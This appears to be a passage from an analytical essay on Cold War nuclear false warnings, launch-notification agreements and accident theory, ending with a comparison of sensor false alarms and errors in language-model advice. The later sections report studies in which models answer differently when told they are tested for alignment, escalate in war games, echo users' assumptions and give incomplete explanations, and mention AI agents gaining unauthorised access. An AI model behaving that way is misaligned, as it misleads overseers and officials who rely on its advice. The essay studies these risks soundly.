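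In 1983 a congressional working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centres" that would also carry urgent messages in an emergency. The centres that opened had no crisis-management role, and leaders kept using the hotline in crises. This separation keeps routine traffic from interfering with urgent messages, but the staff who handle launch notices every week may not be involved when a leader needs to know whether a missile matches a notice.

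In 1989 the two countries also agreed to announce one major exercise with heavy bombers each year, at least 14 days ahead. Brezhnev had complained to Carter about such exercises.

### Explaining an incident

The 1971 agreement also required the two governments to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents, unidentified objects detected by warning systems, and interference with those systems. The obvious channel was the hotline, a direct teletype link they had set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Its main US terminal was in the NMCC.

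The hotline was fast for diplomacy but slow for a missile attack. According to the US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), the National Military Command Center could send Moscow two or three sentences within five minutes of the president approving them. Translating an official message from Moscow took about ten minutes. A question and its answer would therefore have taken about 15 minutes, plus the time Soviet officials needed to read the question and find the answer.

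Under the 1976 protocol, each government kept the full text of six messages, so the sender needed to transmit only a code word and a number.

| Code | What it reports | What the sender does next |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that may have involved a nuclear explosion | Gives details |
| ATOM 222 | Unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems | Asks for urgent clarification |
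| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | Asks for urgent clarification |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, on a path that the other side might misread | Gives details |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident that might lead the sender to misinterpret the other side's actions | Asks for urgent clarification |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident that might lead the other side to misinterpret the sender's actions | Gives details |

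A government that received one of the three requests had to urgently send any relevant information it had. The protocol took effect on 30 March 1977 and apparently stayed secret until the Carter Library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive.

ATOM 222 seems designed for a false warning, but apparently nobody sent it in 1979 or 1980. Hotline messages needed the president's approval, and no one had woken Carter. There was also less reason to ask Moscow once officers had compared their displays and begun to doubt the warning. Asking is also risky, because the other government learns that its opponent may believe it is under attack. A nervous leader might respond by preparing his own forces.

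ATOM 444 is more useful because it comes from the side that knows what happened. A crew that sees its test missile veer off course can report the accident before anyone abroad has worked out where the missile is going. The code also avoids the delay of drafting and translating the first message, though the details must still follow in ordinary language.

States do not always use the warning channels they have. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. Alberque and colleagues report that India did not use its hotlines to alert Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe it was deliberate. A prompt message might not have convinced them, but the delay made it harder to believe that the launch was an accident.

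### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

In January 1995 Russian warning crews detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the crews. Russian officers mistook the rocket for an attack with US submarine-launched missiles.

The 1988 agreement did not apply, because the rocket was not a strategic missile and neither party to the agreement had announced it. Even when it does apply, the agreement governs only the sending of notices between the capitals, and the receiving office must still pass them to the people watching the screens. Only a confirmation from the warning crew would show that they had read a notice, since a receipt from the office in Moscow would show only that it had reached Russia.

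The organisers of NORAD's test of 6 March 1980 had solved this problem with a voice line to everyone watching the screens. Such a line was much easier to set up within one military network than between a foreign government and a Russian radar station.

Writers differ on how dangerous the Norwegian episode was. It looks more alarming than the US false warnings of 1979 and 1980 because it was the only case Barrett and his co-authors knew of in which a serious false warning reached a leader.

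Podvig's account of the Soviet launch procedure suggests a lower risk, because leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before firing. If Russian leaders still followed that procedure in 1995, one rocket was unlikely to lead to a launch. But a president under pressure might not have waited, particularly when the Russian armed forces were in poor condition. The episode is strong evidence that notices can fail to reach the right people, but much weaker evidence that nuclear war was minutes away.

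### Sharing sensor data

The Norwegian rocket strengthened the case for exchanging more than launch notices. In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their countries would continuously share information on missile launches detected by their warning systems. They also raised the possibility of a joint centre where Americans and Russians would work side by side.

For a few weeks around New Year 2000, US and Russian officers sat together at a temporary centre in Colorado and watched data from US sensors, in case computers that misread the new date caused a false warning. Because the centre had one short task, the two governments did not have to agree on how to run a permanent centre.

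In June 2000 they agreed to build a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, with 16 Americans and 19 Russians on its staff and another 62 Russians in support. It would have run around the clock and widened its coverage in three phases:

- first, launches of US and Russian ICBMs and SLBMs;
- then, all detected ballistic missiles with a range of more than 1,500 km or a peak altitude above 500 km;
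- finally, those with a range of more than 500 km or the same peak altitude, and more launches by other countries.

For each ballistic missile, the officers would have received the type of missile, its initial direction, and the times and areas of launch and impact. They would have received these conclusions without the underlying sensor data, so if a computer had mistaken sunlight for a launch, the centre would have passed on the mistake. But officers from the country that had supposedly launched the missile could then have said that there was no launch, and both sides could have compared the report with their own sensor data.

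A second agreement, signed in December 2000, would have added real-time satellite information and notices both before and after each launch. It also covered spacecraft leaving orbit and experiments that might disturb warning systems. If someone had predicted the fall, the agreement could have helped with alarms like the one at Mt. Hebo in October 1979, which a falling rocket body probably caused.

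Alberque and colleagues give several reasons why the centre never opened. The Bush administration, which took office in 2001, put missile defence ahead of joint risk reduction. The governments also disagreed about funding, taxes and liability for accidents. Russia refused to carry out the December agreement while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. Talks resumed under Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range.

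The delay also affected the multilateral Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, which asks its members to announce missile and space launches to one another. The United States held back its notices while it waited for the agreements with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any.

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notice agreements last, while broad and intrusive systems tend to fail. The record supports this conclusion, though the reasons may be partly practical. The 1988 agreement needed two offices and a fax line, while the Moscow centre needed a building, a mixed staff and rules on tax and liability, so a political dispute could stop it at many more points.

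### Can a government trust the other side's data?

A country planning an attack could withhold data or send false data. It could also announce a test as cover for the attack. Alberque and colleagues raise this worry about the launch agreement between India and Pakistan, which allows several launches within one announced period.

A government can guard against this by keeping its own sensors and never letting the other side's data overrule them. In the earlier two-sensor example, the probability of an attack fell from about 1% to about 0.01% when a second working sensor detected nothing. A denial from the supposed attacker should lower it far less. Suppose that a peaceful government would send a denial 99% of the time and an attacking one 95%. The odds of attack would then fall by only about 4%, leaving the probability close to 1%. An officer who treated the denial like a reading from an independent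 sensor would greatly underestimate the risk of attack.

Shared information is more useful when the sender has no reason to lie or the receiver can check it. The United States and Russia would both want to know that an unidentified missile came from a third country. The receiver can also compare a launch notice sent a day ahead with the missile's actual path, and a single announced test could not explain hundreds of missiles.

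Governments have also made some data harder to falsify. Under START I, the 1991 arms treaty, each country had to let the other receive the measurements its missiles broadcast during test flights. Each country had to disclose the radio frequency and, with few exceptions, could not encrypt the signal. But the rules applied only to tests and lapsed in December 2009.

The reply to the objection therefore works well for honest mistakes, though it is weak when someone is deliberately deceptive. The benefit is still large, because every false warning described so far was an honest mistake.

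### What still operates after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. A White House spokeswoman, asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep to its terms while they negotiated, said "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*).

The 1988 launch agreement has no end date, and either government can withdraw with 12 months' written notice. The State Department said in April 2025 that this agreement and the one on bomber exercises would remain in force independently of New START.

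It is harder to establish whether both sides still send the notices, because compliance information is mostly confidential. Alberque and colleagues infer that they do, since neither government has accused the other of stopping. Somewhat better evidence emerged after the United States and 40 other countries called in August 2026 for at least 24 hours' notice of ICBM, SLBM and space launches. Russia's foreign ministry rejected the appeal but said that Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet and the ministry was describing its own government's conduct, but Washington could easily have contradicted a false claim.

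The Oreshnik strike on Ukraine in November 2024 is weaker evidence that Russia complies with the 1988 agreement. Alberque and colleagues, citing the Kyiv Independent, accept that Russia notified the United States beforehand. But the agreement covers only ICBMs and SLBMs, and the Oreshnik is generally classed as an intermediate-range missile, so Russia was probably not required to give notice.

The notice still made sense because US satellites were likely to detect the launch, and officers who knew about it in advance would be less likely to mistake it for an attack on a NATO country. People usually take a notice as a sign that a launch is only a test, but this one covered a real weapon fired at a real target.

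Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin against interfering in the US election by hacking. It remained in force as of January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. In February 2026 the US military command in Europe restored contact between senior US and Russian commanders, which had lapsed in 2021. The two countries still have no joint centre for sensor data, so each has to judge a warning mainly from its own sensors. This matters more for Russia, which has at most four working warning satellites.

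### A US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one uses "AI incidents" instead. The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

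The channel's purpose closely resembles that of the 1976 protocol, which was to explain an incident before the other side misread it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let the two countries alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected a meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

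The 1976 protocol listed six situations and gave the exact text for each. The governments published no comparable list when they announced the AI channel. The White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify a message or what it would contain, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). By 17 November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

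Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested likely triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one to be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

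Triolo also identified a problem that the Cold War agreements hardly faced. A government normally knows when its forces have launched a missile, but it may not know what a private company's AI agent has done. He argued that each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, officials might learn of an attack by one of their own country's systems only when the other government asked about it.

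China has resisted a formal launch notification agreement with the United States because it fears revealing operational secrets, although it did notify Washington before an ICBM test over the Pacific in 2024. An AI company or its government might be just as reluctant to describe a failure in detail, since an account of how a model got past its controls could help a rival or an attacker.

The triggers these specialists suggested mostly involve an AI system itself doing something harmful. If a language model gave an official a false account of an adversary's intentions, there might be no victim to report it, and the government that relied on the advice might not realise anything had gone wrong.

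## Whether the warning organisations learned

A safeguard lasts only as long as an organisation pays for it and maintains it. NORAD and the Pentagon corrected many faults after the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, but sociologists disagree about whether corrections can ever make a warning system safe. Some think a complicated, fast-moving system will always produce an accident nobody planned for, while others think a well-run organisation can keep such accidents extremely rare.

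### Why some accidents may be unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic view, normal-accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As set out by Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators.
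2. Designers therefore add safeguards, such as backups, buffers and alarms.
3. In an interactively complex system, small failures occasionally combine in a way that nobody foresaw. The combination defeats the safeguards and baffles the operators.
4. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.
5. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have an accident sooner or later, however hard people try.

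Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the system's structure, though it may be very rare.

Interactive complexity comes from shared components, feedback loops and controls that affect one another. Operators often have to monitor these through indirect readings. Tight coupling means steps must follow in a fixed order, with little slack and no time to pause. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

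The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened at the plant before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them, but the combination produced accurate readings that misled them, and they made things worse by following their training.

Perrow concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign systems of this kind if they could kill hundreds of people at once. Redesign can work, as it did in air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible.

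Perrow includes military early warning in a chart of the systems most prone to such accidents. NORAD's computers were complex. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) quotes an Air Force study that found missile warning, air defence, staff support and system control all ran on the same processor with interlinked software. Many software changes took 18 to 24 months, and Air Force planners wrote that the links between functions "unnecessarily increase the risks" of making changes.

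Some steps were more tightly coupled than others. SAC could start its bombers' engines and shut them down again, so there was time to correct an error at that step. Launch under attack allowed only minutes and could not be reversed. By Perrow's reasoning, the launch decision was therefore the most dangerous part of the system, and giving the president more time would help more than fixing another computer fault.

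Perrow also describes a dilemma in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires decisions at the top, where people can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the operators closest to an odd failure. In the US, a duty officer could order engines started, but only the president could order a launch. This was a reasonable compromise, though it left the launch decision to the person least likely to notice that a display looked wrong.

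The weak point is the fifth step, because "sooner or later" could mean any length of time. An accident expected once in 10,000 years is a very different problem from one expected once in 50 years.

### Sagan and the high-reliability theorists

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety*, applied the theory to accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. According to Perrow, he added that people in organisations have limited time and attention, so whether they connect a problem with its solution depends partly on chance, and that groups inside an organisation have their own interests. Both made training less effective and often kept the nuclear forces from learning from accidents or led them to draw harmful lessons.

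Investigators have a reason to blame an operator rather than the design, because they can then recommend better training instead of an expensive overhaul that would embarrass the people who approved the design. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Sagan's view, officials blamed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 on a person with the wrong tape or a cheap chip, and persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof". An officer who expects punishment also has a reason to hide small faults, so few reported faults may mean either that an organisation is safe or that its staff are afraid to report them.

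Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues began from organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers. Their high-reliability theory attributes this success to how people run the organisation. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the main conditions:

- several independent channels for communicating and deciding;
- authority for the people closest to a problem to act quickly;
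- a strong safety culture;
- continuous operation and training;
- learning from accidents and near misses;
- simulation of possible failures.

The two camps disagree most about redundancy and learning. La Porte and Roberts count backups as a source of safety, while Sagan argued that they can create new faults. High-reliability theorists expect a good organisation to study its mistakes, but Sagan expected its members to protect themselves. According to Perrow, Sagan tested both theories on the nuclear record and found high-reliability theory inadequate, though Perrow is not neutral, since he developed the rival theory.

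### Evidence that they did not learn

The refusal to pay for an isolated test computer before 1979 is strong evidence for Sagan's argument. NORAD's officers had identified the danger, but the money came only after newspapers had reported a false warning.

The warning organisations also had problems with the organisations above them. In 1975, eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared the work on the 427M computers, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. GAO reported that NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the programme's managers to move to Colorado. A review group recommended a single contracting manager in 1977, but the Air Force division in charge of most of the contracts rejected this. The system was originally due in 1976. If the Air Force had met that date, engineers would probably have had much less to test on the live computers in November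 1979.

The first official verdict on that incident was generous. In a covering note that Odom had prepared, Brzezinski told Carter that Brown thought the system "has been vindicated". In his own, more careful memorandum, Brown admitted several errors and wrote that the incident caused him "real concern", but he also wrote that "the systems worked as designed" and were fundamentally sound. This assessment was fair to the officers, who had quickly seen through the false attack, but too favourable to a design that had let the attack onto their screens.

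In March 1980, Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. Less than three months later, NORAD again sent out false attack counts, though the cause was different.

After the June alerts, Brown promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but make their repairs with "a minimum of publicity", according to the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June. Brown had a reason for discretion, since he worried about how Moscow saw US control of its weapons. An organisation can learn in secret, but secrecy keeps out independent critics. In 1982, a House committee recommended quarterly reports to Congress on NORAD's modernisation. Defense officials called this "a little much for us to do", and three years later Bowsher found no evidence that they had sent any.

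The most important evidence that the repairs were not enough is Bowsher's testimony to Congress in September 1985. He said that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures, but that "false events have not stopped". He gave no figures, so his testimony doesn't show whether they had become less frequent.

Replacing the computers also went badly. In 1982 the Pentagon promised new ones by 1987. By 1986 the date had slipped to between 1989 and 1992, and NORAD was making its own spare parts for machines that the manufacturer no longer serviced. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of the five modernisation programmes was working after almost eight years. The Air Force expected to need at least five more years and another $535 million. The Pentagon was bad at delivering computers, but that isn't quite the same as failing to learn, because its officials had long agreed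 that the old ones had to be replaced.

### Evidence that they did

Nobody took an irreversible step in any of the false warnings. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people caught the machines' errors. Officers began to doubt the display within a minute in November 1979 and within a few minutes in June 1980. Ending an incident was slower, and on 3 June it took half an hour.

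GAO judged in 1981 that the November and June failures had been preventable and that the new test facility and message checks should keep them from recurring. It added that false reports like the one from Mt. Hebo could happen again because no system can cover all exceptions.

If GAO was right, those failures support Sagan's argument about organisations better than Perrow's argument that such accidents are unavoidable. Perrow reserves the term "system accident" for cases in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, so he excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Running a simulated attack on a live warning computer was an avoidable mistake, and so was sending missile counts without an error code.

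Even Sagan's account needs some qualification. The Pentagon blamed the June alerts on "faulty message design" as well as the chip, and Brown ordered a review of the entire warning system. In July 1980 he warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert", which suggests he did not consider the system foolproof. NORAD had also investigated the six-second anomaly of 28 May before anything serious happened, as high-reliability theorists would expect, though it did not find the fault in time.

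Some improvements went beyond fixing the particular faults. Bowsher reported that NORAD had built a backup that could bypass the whole 427M system. The Pentagon had also funded a power supply to cover the five or six minutes that the computers could be down after losing commercial power.

The best evidence of learning comes from Bruce Blair, usually a critic. According to the National Security Archive, he wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alert measures. With Bowsher's testimony, this suggests that the organisations became better at not reacting to false events, though they did not stop them. That would be a real gain, but the conclusion rests on one writer's account of a largely secret record.

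### How a safety check created a fault

NORAD's line-check message shows how redundancy can do harm. NORAD sent it constantly to expose broken lines, but Borning noted that it had the same form as an attack message, so a faulty chip could turn a routine check into a false report of an attack.

Suppose a chip corrupts one message in a million, and NORAD tests its lines every second with a message in the format used for attack warnings. A false missile count would then appear about every 12 days. If NORAD used that format only ten times a day, the same chip would produce a false count about once every 270 years.

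A backup can also encourage people to take more risk. On 6 June NORAD put its computers back into the configuration that had failed three days earlier, with a new software trap to catch false counts. The trap did not work, and the engineers might have been more cautious without it.

The direct lines from the sensors to SAC were also redundant, and they helped officers recognise every one of these false warnings because they carried separate evidence about whether missiles were in the air. The line check only sent more traffic through equipment that could already raise a false alarm. An engineer considering a new safeguard should ask what it could wrongly report as well as what it could catch.

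### What a near miss shows

Accidents with nuclear weapons provide a larger sample than false warnings. Blair (2014), reviewing a history by Eric Schlosser, cites a document listing incidents that involved at least 1,200 US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968. The incidents included 32 serious accidents, and none led to a full nuclear explosion on US soil.

If each serious accident had the same independent chance *q* of a full explosion, the chance of 32 accidents without one is (1 − *q*)³². This falls below 5% only if *q* is above about 9%. This record is therefore good evidence against a risk of one in five per accident, but not against one in 20.

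The outcomes of false warnings prove even less. Four threat assessment conferences were held between January 1979 and June 1980, and none led to war. If each had had a 50% chance of starting one, all four would still have ended without war about 6% of the time. Showing from outcomes alone that the risk was below one in 1,000 per alarm would take about 3,000 comparable alarms without a war. The thousands of routine conferences don't count towards that total because they tested the safeguards much less.

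A caught false alarm can be good or bad news, depending on what people believed beforehand. The annual risk is the number of serious false alarms a year multiplied by the share that get past every safeguard. A caught alarm raises the estimate of how many occur and lowers the estimate of the share that get through.

Suppose officials start with beliefs equivalent to having seen one serious alarm in ten years and one failure to catch an alarm in 20. They then see three alarms in seven months and catch them all.

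| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms a year | 1 in 10 years, or 0.10 | 4 in 10.6 years, or 0.38 |
| Share that get through | 1 in 20, or 5% | 1 in 23, or 4.3% |
| Annual risk | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The estimated risk has more than tripled, although the safeguards worked every time. The same events would be reassuring if the officials had already known the alarm rate well and had seen only two earlier alarms, one of which got through. Three catches would then cut the estimated chance of an alarm getting through from one in two to one in five.

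What stopped the alarm also matters, because luck can prevent a disaster when safeguards don't. Perrow cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal. The plants deserve no credit for avoiding such a disaster, which didn't happen because other conditions were missing, such as a crowd nearby with no warning. In June 1980, catching the error was partly a success because the direct sensor data was a designed safeguard. The wildly inconsistent missile counts and the absence of a military confrontation were luck.

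Lists of close calls can mislead in the other direction. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation introduces its list by saying that, with less caution or an unlucky coincidence, "escalation to nuclear war can easily be imagined". That may be true of every case, but how easily people can imagine a coincidence is weak evidence of how often it would happen.

### What would separate the two theories

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence for either theory, because both imply that catastrophes are rare. If Perrow's theory implied a 1% risk each year and high-reliability theory 0.1%, the chances of 40 years without a war would be 67% and 96%. Those years would favour high-reliability theory by a factor of only 1.4. Each side can also explain away an awkward result. After an accident, a high-reliability theorist can say that the organisation was never a good example. After a long quiet period, Perrow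 can say that the wrong combination of failures has not happened yet.

Smaller events would be more revealing.

| Evidence | What Perrow and Sagan would expect | What high-reliability theorists would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False events after repairs | New kinds replace the old ones | The total falls | They continued until at least 1985; no public count |
| Warnings from staff before an incident | Managers set aside the costly ones | Managers act on them | The test computer came only after an incident |
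| Minor faults | Many go unrecorded | Staff record and study them | No records before June 1980 |
| Reactions to false events | Some still lead to alerts | They become milder | No alerts after 1980, according to Blair |

Only the second and third rows clearly support the critics, and both mostly concern the period before the reforms. The first row could settle the question if NORAD had kept good logs.

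NORAD's spokesmen had said there were two or three false transmissions a year. Suppose Perrow would expect them to continue at three a year, while high-reliability theorists would expect repairs to cut them to one. If the events are independent, a count of *n* over five years is 3ⁿ × e^(−10) times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. A count of 15 would favour Perrow's view by about 650 to one, and a count of five would favour the high-reliability theorists' view by about 90 to one. The comparison would have to start after June 1980, because the total might otherwise rise only from staff having begun to record the events.

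Even a clear fall in false warnings would not show whether better training or better design had caused it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson, an MIT engineer, also wrote the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, which credits nuclear command systems with having been very safe in the past and recommends a return to rigorous engineering. Separating the two causes would require comparing command posts that changed their equipment with others that changed only their training. Some of the necessary data may still be classified, because Bowsher gave Congress GAO's fuller assessment of the warning system in a closed session.

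## How errors in language-model advice differ from false alarms

The Cold War's false warnings were about a physical fact, whether missiles were in the air. A language model can also get such facts wrong. But officials can ask it what an adversary intends or how to respond, and no satellite or radar can check those answers.

### What officials use language models for

In a crisis, a model could summarise reports that arrive faster than people can read them, infer an adversary's intentions from its words and actions, or propose options and predict their consequences. Of these outputs, only a summary has a source document that people can check it against.

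Summarising is the best-documented military use of AI. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that the Pentagon uses AI much as consumers do, to condense large amounts of information, and that it can also help officers war-game different scenarios. In 2025 the US Air Force was letting its members experiment with a chatbot called NIPRGPT. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) warned that without tests designed for military tasks, nobody could reliably predict how such models would behave. By June 2026, 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using a portal called GenAI.mil, and officials were drafting reports to Congress with it (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s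 enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

There is less evidence of use in military operations, and it comes mostly from press reports. Euronews' *Inside the US’s AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026) cites American reports that the military used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Similar reports say Claude helped prepare an operation against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *UI v smrtonosni vlogi*, on the Slovenian news site 24ur, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US commanders used Claude for intelligence, target selection and battlefield simulations. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, guessed that its role in Venezuela was more modest, such as looking through maps and following local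 media. The Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and turned to OpenAI.

CBS News also reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's technology in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence. This use could be anything from scheduling maintenance to assessing threats. None of these accounts describes a model advising a leader during a nuclear alert. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence the assessments and options that reach those people, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

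### Two hundred missiles and a bluff

Suppose a model writes in a summary that an adversary has launched 200 missiles. A duty officer can check the satellite display immediately, and radar should detect real missiles within about ten minutes of launch. If both systems are working and show nothing by then, the claim is almost certainly false.

If the model's answer is "the mobilisation is a bluff", the officer can confirm that troops have moved, but a bluffing government also moves real troops to be taken seriously. Whether the answer is right depends on what the government's leaders will do next, which they may not have decided yet.

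Bayes' rule shows how little the available evidence helps. In the earlier example, one alarm from a good sensor multiplied the odds of an attack by 990. Suppose that field hospitals appear near the border in 90% of real preparations for war and in 60% of bluffs. Seeing them multiplies the odds that the threat is real by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. About 17 independent clues of this strength would equal one sensor alarm. The clues would probably not be independent, because a government that is bluffing can stage many of them together.

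If no attack comes, waiting may not show whether the mobilisation was a bluff or a firm response changed the adversary's mind. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) met a similar problem in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, which tested models on the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments in the war, gave the models only the news available at each, and asked 42 questions that they could later check against events. Even then, the right answer to some questions was "not yet" rather than "no". The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals and unstable leaderships.

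A human analyst who calls a mobilisation a bluff is as hard to refute as a language model that does so. Cold War officers relied on such judgments too, as Petrov did when he thought a surprise attack unlikely. Errors in language-model advice therefore differ from false alarms partly because they are errors of judgment rather than measurement, and people make those errors too. But a language model can put a judgment in the same paragraph, and the same confident prose, as its summary of the facts, and an official in a hurry may not tell them apart.

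### Six points of comparison

| | False alarm from a sensor or computer | Error in a model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fact to check it against? | Yes, usually within minutes | Yes for a summary; often not for intentions or options |
| Is it a discrete event? | Yes | Often not |
| Does it look abnormal? | Sometimes obviously | Rarely |
| Can engineers reproduce it? | Sometimes | They can repeat the question, but the answer may change |
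| Can anyone measure how often it happens? | Yes, with good records | Yes for summaries; hardly at all for intentions |
| Did the user's question help cause it? | No | Possibly |

The false missile counts of 3 June 1980 appeared on a screen at a specific time and stopped about 18 minutes later, so officers could log them and confer about them. When a language model leaves the words "low confidence" out of an intelligence summary, the omission produces no visible event for anyone to log.

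Some errors can't be seen in any single answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts that varied in five ways, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. The probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. But when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", the number of civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 of them. An official reading one answer could not have seen this shift, which Chupilkin measured from 320 ratings per model with the sentence and 320 without.

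A model's errors also tend to look normal, because its bad advice usually has the same grammar and format as its good advice. In the false alarm of June 1980, by contrast, one screen showed 2,020 missiles while another showed none. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and in one game OpenAI's GPT-5.2 described a series of nuclear strikes as "controlled but decisive" and limited to military targets. An official can ask for the reasoning behind such a plan, but Chupilkin cites research showing that models' explanations can omit what affected the answer.

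A language model's error is easier to reproduce than a false alarm in one respect. NORAD's engineers never managed to recreate the failure of November 1979, whereas anyone who has saved a prompt can send it again thousands of times. The answer may differ each time, though, because a model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. Jensen and colleagues (2026) put every question to eight models five times. On nuclear escalation, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, some answers chose a nuclear threat or strike while others did not. The order of the options also changed between runs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

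If a model gives a dangerous recommendation one time in five, an investigator who repeats the question five times has about a one in three chance of never seeing it. Engineers can remove much of the randomness, but this only makes a wrong answer repeatable. A version of Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though in only 1.9% of its answers. A company can also change its model without notice, so the version that gave the advice may be gone when the inquiry starts.

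People can measure the error rate of a language model's summaries by comparing them with the original reports, and 300 in a row without a mistake would be good evidence of an error rate below 1% on similar material. Nobody can measure the error rate of a model's judgments about whether a nuclear-armed state is bluffing, because there have been too few nuclear crises and historians still argue about what some of the leaders intended.

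The last difference is that the user can contribute to the error, because a model's answer depends on the wording of the question. An officer's expectations can affect how he interprets a radar screen, but not what it shows. In Chupilkin's experiment, the added sentence about human values cut the average willingness to start a war from about 21 to 7. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same decision in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

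Models also adjust their answers to what the user seems to believe, according to research that Chupilkin cites. An official who asks how to respond to "this bluff" has already assumed that the adversary is bluffing, which is the point that most needs checking. A bad answer would repeat that assumption as advice instead of challenging it, so investigators would need a record of the question as well as the answer.

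### What the crisis simulations found

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, found that most of the models it tested escalated conflicts between invented countries. The paper suggested that the models had learned from a literature that covers how nations escalate more than how they de-escalate. Payne recounts that Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China war game the same year, and that the models were more aggressive. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

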